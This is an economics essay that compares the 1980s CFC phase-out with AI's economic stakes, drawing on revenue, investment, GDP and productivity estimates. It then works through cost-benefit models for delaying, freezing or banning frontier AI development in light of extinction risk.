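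In January 1990, DuPont still objected to a faster phase-out. It testified that moving the date forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. The next year its executives encouraged the EPA to go faster, and President George H. W. Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995, six months earlier than the date DuPont had warned about.

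Britain came to support deeper cuts later in 1988. A week after DuPont's announcement, a minister said he had no plans to meet ICI about ending production, though ICI was rapidly increasing its investment in substitutes (Hansard, 1988). In July the government was still asking Parliament to encourage voluntary cuts beyond the treaty (Hansard, 1988). By October it wanted the world to cut emissions by at least 85 percent (Hansard, 1988). It announced this when its scientific advisers published a new report, but by then ICI, Britain's largest producer, also had a reason to want the change because of its investment in substitutes.

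### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

By early 1987 the strongest American opposition to a treaty came from within the government. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials, including some from the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, who questioned the science and opposed the second round of cuts, which would raise the total reduction from 20 to 50 percent. George Shultz's State Department and the EPA defended the second round. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reconstructs the dispute from declassified records. Benedick recalled that American industry stayed out of the dispute, which left Hodel's group defending companies that had already accepted limits.

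The Council of Economic Advisers submitted its study that May. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a memo by one of the Council's three members, put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 percent cut at about 100 times the costs. The further 30 percent cut also appeared worthwhile, though by a smaller margin. Moore raised the estimated benefits by assuming that people would not protect themselves from the sun and that cancer treatment would not improve. But the benefits of the freeze and 20 percent cut would exceed the costs even if the estimate were much too high.

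The Council of Economic Advisers was also credible to officials who disliked regulation. In its talking points for a June 18 meeting with Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), the Council compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf and stressed that it had been skeptical at first. It also warned that if Congress or the courts imposed limits on the United States alone, American industry would become less competitive while foreign producers got "a free ride." A treaty could therefore appeal even to people whose main concern was American business.

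Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick credited Shultz's personal intervention. The National Security Archive calls the change something of a mystery, but says that the Council's study must have played a major role and that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. Opponents had also damaged their own case by suggesting hats and sunglasses as a solution, which Congress and the press ridiculed. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, says that economic arguments played a significant role. He worked on the Council's staff at the time, so he was well placed to know but also had a stake in the answer.

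### Why climate policy would be harder

Maxwell and Briscoe call the partnership between DuPont and environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy." They advise regulators to look for companies that would gain from a limit, because firms in the same industry often have different interests. Large chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, while small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose their business.

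Maxwell and Briscoe also warn against treating the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy. With CFCs, fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to gain from the new markets, and the costs were spread thinly among users. With climate change, they expected the costs to fall heavily on particular groups and the benefits to be spread widely. MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) adds that the new chemicals could more or less directly replace CFCs, but nothing could replace fossil fuels so easily.

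## How large are the economic stakes in AI?

Annual sales of a few billion dollars give a fair idea of how large the CFC business was. For AI, people quote four different quantities, often in the same argument: what customers pay for it, what companies spend on data centers, what investors think AI companies are worth, and what AI has added to the economy's output. In late 2026, customers were paying the two leading AI companies about $130 billion a year, while investors valued one of those companies at more than ten times that amount.

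### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

Headlines often give annualized revenue instead, which is what a company would take in over a year at its latest pace of sales. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). When a company is growing quickly, this measure far exceeds actual sales. Anthropic took in only $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Annualized figures can also be unreliable.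 Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion, far below earlier reports. It had not risen by the end of November, and the company's quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

The two annualized figures add up to $131 billion, or about 0.1 percent of world GDP, roughly ten times the share that CFC sales had in the late 1980s. The true total is higher, because this sum excludes Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, whose AI sales are harder to separate from the rest of their business.

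### What companies spend

Capital spending is several times larger than revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on lasting assets in 2025, equal to 1.31 percent of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve data file *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash these companies earn from their operations.

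Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon, the largest spender, also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the national accounts instead. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Americans bought computers before the AI boom too, so a better measure of what AI has added is how far this spending has risen above its 2015–2022 trend, which Furman calculates as 1.3 percent of GDP.

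Projected spending is larger still. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. This would require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent building its railroads, highways or electric grid.

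Anthropic alone has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, eleven times its annualized revenue. About half is due by the end of 2030. Adding these commitments to the cloud companies' spending would count some data centers twice, because Amazon and Google build capacity partly to rent it to Anthropic. Companies can also delay or cancel plans. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to labor unions, complains in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that headlines about one company spending $800 billion on AI usually refer to a plan covering five to ten years.

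This spending is a bet on future sales. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending.

### What investors think AI is worth

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 when it prepared to list on the stock market in late 2026, the Milwaukee Sun reported. That price valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, about 17 times its annualized revenue.

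Furman finds that seven companies central to the data center boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those figures imply that the seven grew from about a seventh of the market to about a quarter. Some of these companies also earn a great deal from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so the figures don't measure the value of AI itself.

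Even for a company that sells only AI, expected profits can differ widely from the technology's value to society. EPI points out that AI could raise productivity greatly and still disappoint investors. Competition might force AI companies to keep prices low, so that most of the gain would go to their customers. Investors could also earn large returns from modest improvements if a few companies gained enough market power to charge high prices.

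### Why AI can dominate growth and add little to GDP

In May 2026 David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, wrote that AI had made up 75 percent of US economic growth in the first quarter. To see where such a figure comes from, start with the definition of GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center in Virginia, of which $80 million goes to a server manufacturer in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $80 million, so GDP rises by $20 million. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures production inside the country and the investment figure includes the foreign servers, not because imports harm the economy.

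Bove gives the numbers that Sacks's claim appears to be based on. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2 percent, or 76 percent of the total. This calculation leaves out imports. By the same method, consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54 percent, so these two shares alone add up to 130 percent.

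Soto and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve, do subtract imports. Their method combines investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Working from the figures in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, one can reduce the 75 percent claim in steps:

| First quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | Contribution to growth | Share of 2% growth |
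|---|---|---|
| Information equipment, software and research, before imports | 1.52 points | 76% |
| Software, data centers, power and computers, before imports | 1.18 points | 59% |
| The same categories after net imports of computers | 0.73 points | 37% |
| The amount above their 2022–2024 average | 0.47 points | 23% |

The last step matters because companies were already buying software and computers before the boom. The 23 percent figure is still a rough estimate, since the categories include payroll programs and office laptops. The result also varies widely by quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, computer investment added 0.57 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 0.61, so these purchases added nothing to GDP.

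A share of growth can also sound larger than it is. When GDP grows at an annual rate of 2 percent, it rises by about 0.5 percent in a quarter, and 25 percent of that increase is a little over 0.1 percent of GDP.

Furman addresses the more useful question of how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. He uses FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He assumes that imports make up 75 percent of the extra data center spending, which leaves American producers with extra sales worth about 0.3 percent of GDP. In the model, these producers and their workers then spend more, but the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages home building and other investment. On balance, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been. It is about 0.6 percent higher if he includes the stock market boom, because people spend more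 when their shares rise.

These are total gains since mid-2024, and the economy grew by roughly 5 percent over those two years. The building boom therefore accounts for about 6 percent of that growth, or 12 percent with the stock market included. Furman finds that if data center spending and the stock gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, "nothing resembling a recession." He warns that this is only one model, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make the 75 percent claim true.

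EPI's estimate is somewhat higher. Its chief economist, Bivens, sets out the calculation in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*. Investment in AI-related categories added about 0.4 points a year to growth from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025, or about 0.35 points more. He then supposes that share prices fall from 40 times earnings to 30. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar lost, which comes to $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. The two effects add up to about 1 percent of GDP.

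Bivens calls these estimates aggressive. He does not subtract imports from the investment figure. He also attributes the entire fall in share prices to AI, although he notes that AI-related companies account for only 50 to 60 percent of the market's rise since 2022. Counting only their share would lower the stock market effect to 0.3–0.4 percent, very close to Furman's. A later summary, EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, raises the combined effect to "over a percentage point" but says the import share is still an open question.

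### What AI has done for productivity

Everything in these calculations comes from building AI or from owning shares in it. They leave out whatever companies gain by using it.

So far that gain is hard to find in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had little effect on productivity to date. They think the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees the same pickup as the start of the gains from AI, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

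Comparing industries is one way to test the two readings. If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries where workers can use AI most. In the Federal Reserve data, productivity in early 2026 was growing about 1.3 percentage points faster in information, finance and professional services than in construction, transport and hospitality. That gap was smaller than the 1.8 points recorded in early 2019, long before ChatGPT. This favors the view of Carollo and colleagues for now, though older differences between industries could be hiding a new effect from AI.

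The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) does not list AI separately in the national accounts. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) find some evidence that AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker when they set up the analysis differently. Executives, however, increasingly credit AI for productivity gains when they speak to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that they perceived larger gains than their companies' figures showed.

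Most companies also still use AI lightly or not at all. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Among those with 250 or more employees, the share that had used it rose from 30 percent at the end of 2025 to 38 percent in mid-June 2026. Among those with fewer than five employees, it was 20 percent. Fortune reported that the share for all businesses had reached a quarter by December. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit.

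Experiments show that AI helps people with particular tasks, such as writing code. Soto and colleagues explain why a company may gain less than its programmers do. If code still has to wait for testing or a manager's approval, writing it faster may only lengthen the queue.

### Forecasts that add up tasks

Since measured gains are small, most of the value that people attribute to AI comes from forecasts. Economists usually build these by estimating which tasks AI will take over and what that will save:

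Productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could help with × share of those worth handing over × cost saving per task

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low estimate in 2024. He took about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, by value, to be ones that AI could affect. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27 percent of labor costs, and since labor is only part of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 15 percent:

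20% × 23% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

This is the gain over an entire decade. Acemoglu then reduced it to a little over 0.5 percent, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks. Extra investment could bring the rise in GDP to about 1.5 percent, which matches the 0.15 percentage points a year that EPI attributes to him. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI.

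A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for ten years, which compounds to 16 percent. Their forecast is higher than Acemoglu's mostly because they expected AI to do more work. They thought it could automate about a quarter of all work tasks, while Acemoglu's figures imply less than 5 percent. If his formula used a quarter of tasks and kept his 15 percent saving, it would give a gain of almost 4 percent. A 16 percent gain would require a saving of over 60 percent. Goldman Sachs reached its figure by assuming that AI would do much of this work entirely and that the people it replaced would find other productive jobs. Its ten years also begin only once companies have widely adopted AI, whereas Acemoglu's began in 2024.

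Both forecasts date from an earlier stage of the technology. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and his estimate of cost savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2023. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026 the best model did as well on tasks of about twelve hours, according to data that Soto and colleagues take from METR, an organization that tests AI models. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. These are mostly software tasks, but the results suggest that the share of work AI could profitably do is now well above Acemoglu's figure. His caution about adoption has held up better, since most companies still use little of what AI can do.

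More recent forecasts are just as far apart. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Two months later Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations with its model Claude that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In January 2026 it lowered this to about 1 point after allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete. Anthropic profits from high expectations, but its revised estimate is close to Goldman Sachs's adjusted figure. EPI notes that Goldman Sachs expected a third of its 1.5 points to come at the expense of other technologies, which leaves about 1 point.

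Small differences in yearly growth add up to large sums. The table applies each rate for ten years to an economy the size of today's, about $33 trillion:

| Forecast for the United States | Extra growth a year | GDP after ten years | Extra output in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), with added investment | 0.15 points | 1.5% higher | $0.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), after the correction | 1 point | 10% higher | $3.5 trillion |
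| Goldman Sachs (2023), before the correction | 1.5 points | 16% higher | $5.3 trillion |

Even the lowest of these amounts is several times what customers now pay for AI. The highest would have a precedent, because US productivity growth accelerated by about 1.5 percentage points in the late 1990s, as EPI points out.

### If AI does the research

The task formula treats AI as a way to produce the same things more cheaply. AI could also speed up invention, and the most dramatic forecasts depend on this possibility. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already accelerating research. They mention the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools to develop better AI.

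A simple version of the economists' model is:

g = R ÷ Aᵝ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, R is the amount of research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Evidence from computer chips shows this happening. Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. As long as people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers, which limits technological growth.

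If AI does the research, R depends on the number and quality of computers, both of which increase as technology improves. Suppose each doubling of A makes the next doubling require three times as much research, but also allows companies to do four times as much research at once. The next doubling then takes three-quarters as long. If the first took ten years, the next would take seven and a half, then less than six, and technology would become infinitely advanced within 40 years. Some physical limit would have to end the process before that, but growth could become very fast first. If companies could only double their research each time, each doubling would take 50% longer than the last, and growth would slow down.

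Research capacity could rise fourfold because a richer economy can buy more chips, each chip does more, and better algorithms use the chips more efficiently. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. In 2023, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether economic growth could become about ten times faster, or roughly 30 percent a year. They found this plausible if AI could replace human labor in general, but did not think anyone could be very confident of it.

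The strongest reason for doubt is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and people still had to do the rest, the project would finish twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would finish ten times as fast. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that the same applies to a whole economy. As AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on goods it cannot improve, which increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

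Physical work is the most likely bottleneck. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials in which patients take months or years to respond. AI research needs chips and electricity. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has already raised the price of some inputs. Prices for DRAM memory chips exported from South Korea rose by 28 percent in the year to May 2026. Better robots could remove some of these delays, and AI might design experiments that need fewer trials. Growth of 30 percent a year would require AI to remove almost all of these delays, whereas adding 1 percentage point to annual growth would require only that companies make fuller use of what AI can already do.

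### CFCs and AI compared

How far AI exceeds CFCs depends heavily on which quantity one compares. In 2026 dollars, sales by the two leading AI companies are about 20 times world sales of CFCs in the late 1980s. US spending on data centers and computers is about 40 times what Americans spent each year on cooling equipment, if that equipment lasted 15 years. The gap in valuations is vastly greater. DuPont's CFC business earned about $18 million a year, so at ten times profit it would have been worth about half a billion of today's dollars. Anthropic's valuation is nearly 3,000 times that. The contrast is greatest where the figure for AI depends most on the future:

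| Quantity | CFCs, around 1988 | AI, late 2026 | Basis of the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $6–8 billion in 2026 dollars; 0.01% of world GDP | $131 billion for two companies; 0.1% of world GDP | Measured, at the latest pace |
| Yearly US spending on equipment | About $20 billion in 2026 dollars; 0.1% of GDP | $840 billion; 2.5% of GDP | Measured, but includes some non-AI equipment |
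| Value of a leading producer's business | About $0.5 billion in 2026 dollars, for DuPont | Over $1.4 trillion, for Anthropic | Expected profits |
| Effect of investment on US GDP | No separate estimate | 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market | Modeled from measured spending |
| Effect on US productivity so far | No separate estimate | Small and uncertain | Measured |
| US GDP after ten years of use | No comparable forecast | 1.5% to 16% higher | Expected |
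| Growth if AI automates research | Not applicable | Possibly 30% a year | Expected, and highly speculative |

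## What would a limit on AI cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

None of these figures measures the benefit lost because of a limit, which depends on the best alternative the limit still allows. For AI, that alternative is usually another AI system, such as one of today's models or a better model delayed by a year.

### A delay, a freeze and a ban

Many proposals would slow the training of new models but leave existing ones in use, so companies could keep earning money from them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The government could pause the improvement of frontier models by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could instead reserve 70 percent of that power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could forbid companies from using models less than nine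 months old for AI research. Or it could cap the risk each company creates, for example at a 1 percent chance per month of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of control).

A one-year delay in frontier training deprives users of a year's improvement in models for as long as developers stay behind schedule.

Under an indefinite freeze at present capability, businesses could still gain much of the value of existing models, since most use AI lightly or not at all. Their catching up might alone add about 1 percentage point a year to growth. But the freeze would give up whatever better models would have added, including the much faster growth that might follow if AI automated research.

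Investors would lose more than users. Anthropic's valuation is about 17 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect far larger sales, partly from models that don't exist yet. A freeze would also let rivals catch up with the leader. Once several companies sold equally good models, competition would push prices toward cost, much as it did for CFC makers in the 1970s. Share prices would fall even if no customer lost anything, and customers would gain part of what shareholders lost. The fall itself would do some damage, though Furman's estimate suggests it would not cause a recession.

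A ban on most AI use would send people back to the tools of 2022. AI has raised measured productivity very little so far, so the loss in the first year might be modest. The loss would grow each year, because companies would also miss out on gains they have yet to make.

Some rules would cost almost nothing. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that the government build up its ability to regulate AI well if the need becomes clear. They argue that this would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

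Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what customers would lose under stricter policies. The model covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Under one policy, a company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then develops new AI models at the original pace while using spare capacity for more safety work. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years because the later services are worth much more. A milder policy starts with seven and a half months of safety work and serves customers during development. Under this policy, customers lose about half the value of the first two years but only 4.1 percent over five. The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's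 judgments, so these percentages are illustrative.

### What a one-year delay costs

A simpler calculation shows why a delay and a ban differ so much. Suppose AI would bring benefits worth $1 trillion in the first year, growing by 2 percent a year, and that people discount the future at 4 percent a year:

Present value = first-year benefit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) = $1 trillion ÷ 0.02 = $50 trillion

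If a limit eliminates the first year of benefits and they then return to their old path, the loss is $1 trillion, or 2 percent of the $50 trillion total. A permanent ban eliminates the full $50 trillion.

If the limit delayed only the use of AI while laboratories kept improving it, the benefits would return to their old path. A one-year pause in training would delay the improvement too, so the benefits of every later year would arrive a year late. Discounting them for that extra year reduces their value by 4 percent, or $2 trillion. The loss from a real pause would probably fall between these two cases, because chips would keep improving and developers could make up some of the lost time.

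If AI's benefits grow faster, missing the first year loses a smaller share of their total value. With growth of 3.5 percent a year, the benefits would have a present value of $200 trillion, and missing the first year would still cost $1 trillion, but that is only 0.5 percent of the total. Someone who expects the benefits to grow quickly for a long time therefore has a stronger reason to oppose a ban, but no stronger reason to worry about a short delay in use.

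To compare this cost with the risk, let A be the present value of what AI would add and W the value of everything people would have without it. A catastrophe destroys both. Its probability is p without the delay and q with it, and the delay costs a share d of AI's benefits. The delay is worth having if:

(1 − q) × (W + A − dA) > (1 − p) × (W + A)

Rearranging gives the reduction in risk that repays the delay:

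p − q > (1 − q) × d × A ÷ (W + A)

The last fraction is AI's share of all future value. A permanent ban that removed the risk entirely would be worth having only if W were greater than (1 − p) × (W + A), which means that p would have to exceed this share. The table starts from a 10 percent risk of catastrophe:

| AI's share of all future value | Cut in risk that repays a delay costing 2% | Cut in risk that repays a delay costing 4% | Risk above which a permanent ban pays |
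|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 20% |
| Half | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 50% |
| Nearly all | 1.8 points | 3.7 points | Nearly 100% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a permanent ban is not worth its cost in any of the cases. A one-year delay is worth its cost in every case if it cuts the risk to about 6 percent, and in half of the cases if it cuts the risk to 9 percent. If the catastrophe destroyed only a tenth of all value, the delay would have to reduce its probability by about ten times as much.

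### How much risk is growth worth?

AI's share of future value depends on how much people value extra wealth compared with staying alive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of that choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c. Death has a utility of zero, so the constant ū has to be large enough to make life worth living. Jones sets ū so that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption.

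If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, ten times as much gives 6.9, and unlimited consumption gives 7. Since no amount of wealth could make life more than a sixth better, people with this utility function would not risk much to become richer. If γ is 1, ten times today's consumption gives a utility of 8.3, and utility has no upper limit.

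In the first version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, society should stop immediately in both cases.

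The second version has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent, and mortality may fall by half. Society should go ahead if the risk is below this cutoff:

Cutoff risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

This is the same quantity as AI's share of all future value. Jones considered only adopting AI immediately or never, but his formulas can also price a one-year delay, which gives the last column below:

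| γ | Mortality with AI | Cutoff risk for adopting AI now rather than never | Cut in risk that repays a one-year delay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Unchanged | 35% | 0.7 points |
| 2 | Unchanged | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | Unchanged | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| 1.01 | Halved | 57% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | Halved | 29% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | Halved | 26.5% | 0.6 points |

Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people will accept a considerable risk of death for that. Wealth alone cannot raise the cutoff as much. With γ at 2, the cutoff would be only 7.1 percent even if AI made consumption infinite overnight.

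The cutoffs for a tolerable risk of extinction vary from about 2 to 57 percent, but a one-year delay never has to reduce the risk by much more than 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. So a reader could accept Jones's most favorable case for AI, in which a 57 percent chance of extinction is tolerable, and still prefer to wait a year for a modest gain in safety. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause was best under some of the assumptions.

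Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the cutoff falls, because the future lives lost to extinction count for more. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer. Poorer people should accept more risk than richer people, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

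The choice of γ is partly a value judgment. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that taking the risk can be justified only if utility has no upper limit, and that even then society should spend heavily to reduce it.

### Paying for safety

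Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years and the money eliminates the risk, this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

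The model accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, and the best level averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

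These results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the distant future, justifies much more spending against catastrophes. As a precedent, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

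One percent of US GDP is now about $330 billion a year, more than twice the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By the same reasoning, a limit on AI that cost this much in lost output could be worth it if it reduced risk as effectively as the spending in the model. But Jones has no data on how effective such spending would be, and instead assumes in the simulations that spending a year's GDP would eliminate anywhere from none to 99 percent of the avoidable risk.

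### When a better technology should spread more slowly

AI could also do great harm without ending human life, for example through disinformation or cyberattacks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast industries should adopt a technology that may have such harmful uses. In its model, people grow more confident in the technology with each year without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries cannot go back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the new one has become.

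An industry should switch when:

Yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × present value of the loss

The loss is the output of the old technology plus the damage from the new one, minus what the new one still produces. Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one 2. The yearly chance of disaster is 0.5 percent, and half of industries would be unable to switch back. After a disaster, the new technology would do damage worth three times its output. The old technology's output grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent:

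| Growth of the new technology | Yearly gain from switching | Expected loss per year | Switch now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3.8% a year | 1.0 | 5.1 | No |

The faster-growing technology is the one to postpone. After a disaster, its damage would grow at 3.8 percent a year, almost as fast as people discount it, so the present value of the loss is very large. Waiting a year also costs only 0.2 percent of the technology's present value, compared with 1.4 percent for the slower-growing one.

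Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20 percent chance of a hidden danger. Adoption across the economy should ideally take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Without regulation, companies would adopt it faster because they bear only part of the damage they cause.

The result holds only if the damage is severe. If the harm after a disaster is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If use itself reveals the harms, some early adoption is valuable. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still contain them. Acemoglu and Lensman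 propose a compatible policy that lets industries with little potential for harm adopt freely while the most dangerous uses wait.

### The cost of waiting in lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, has since set out the case against long delays. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

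The average living person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, instead of never, would then lengthen the average life if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

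The answer changes when waiting makes AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5 percent of people die each year until the launch, while safety research lowers the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when:

Yearly fall in risk > 2.5% × (1 − risk)

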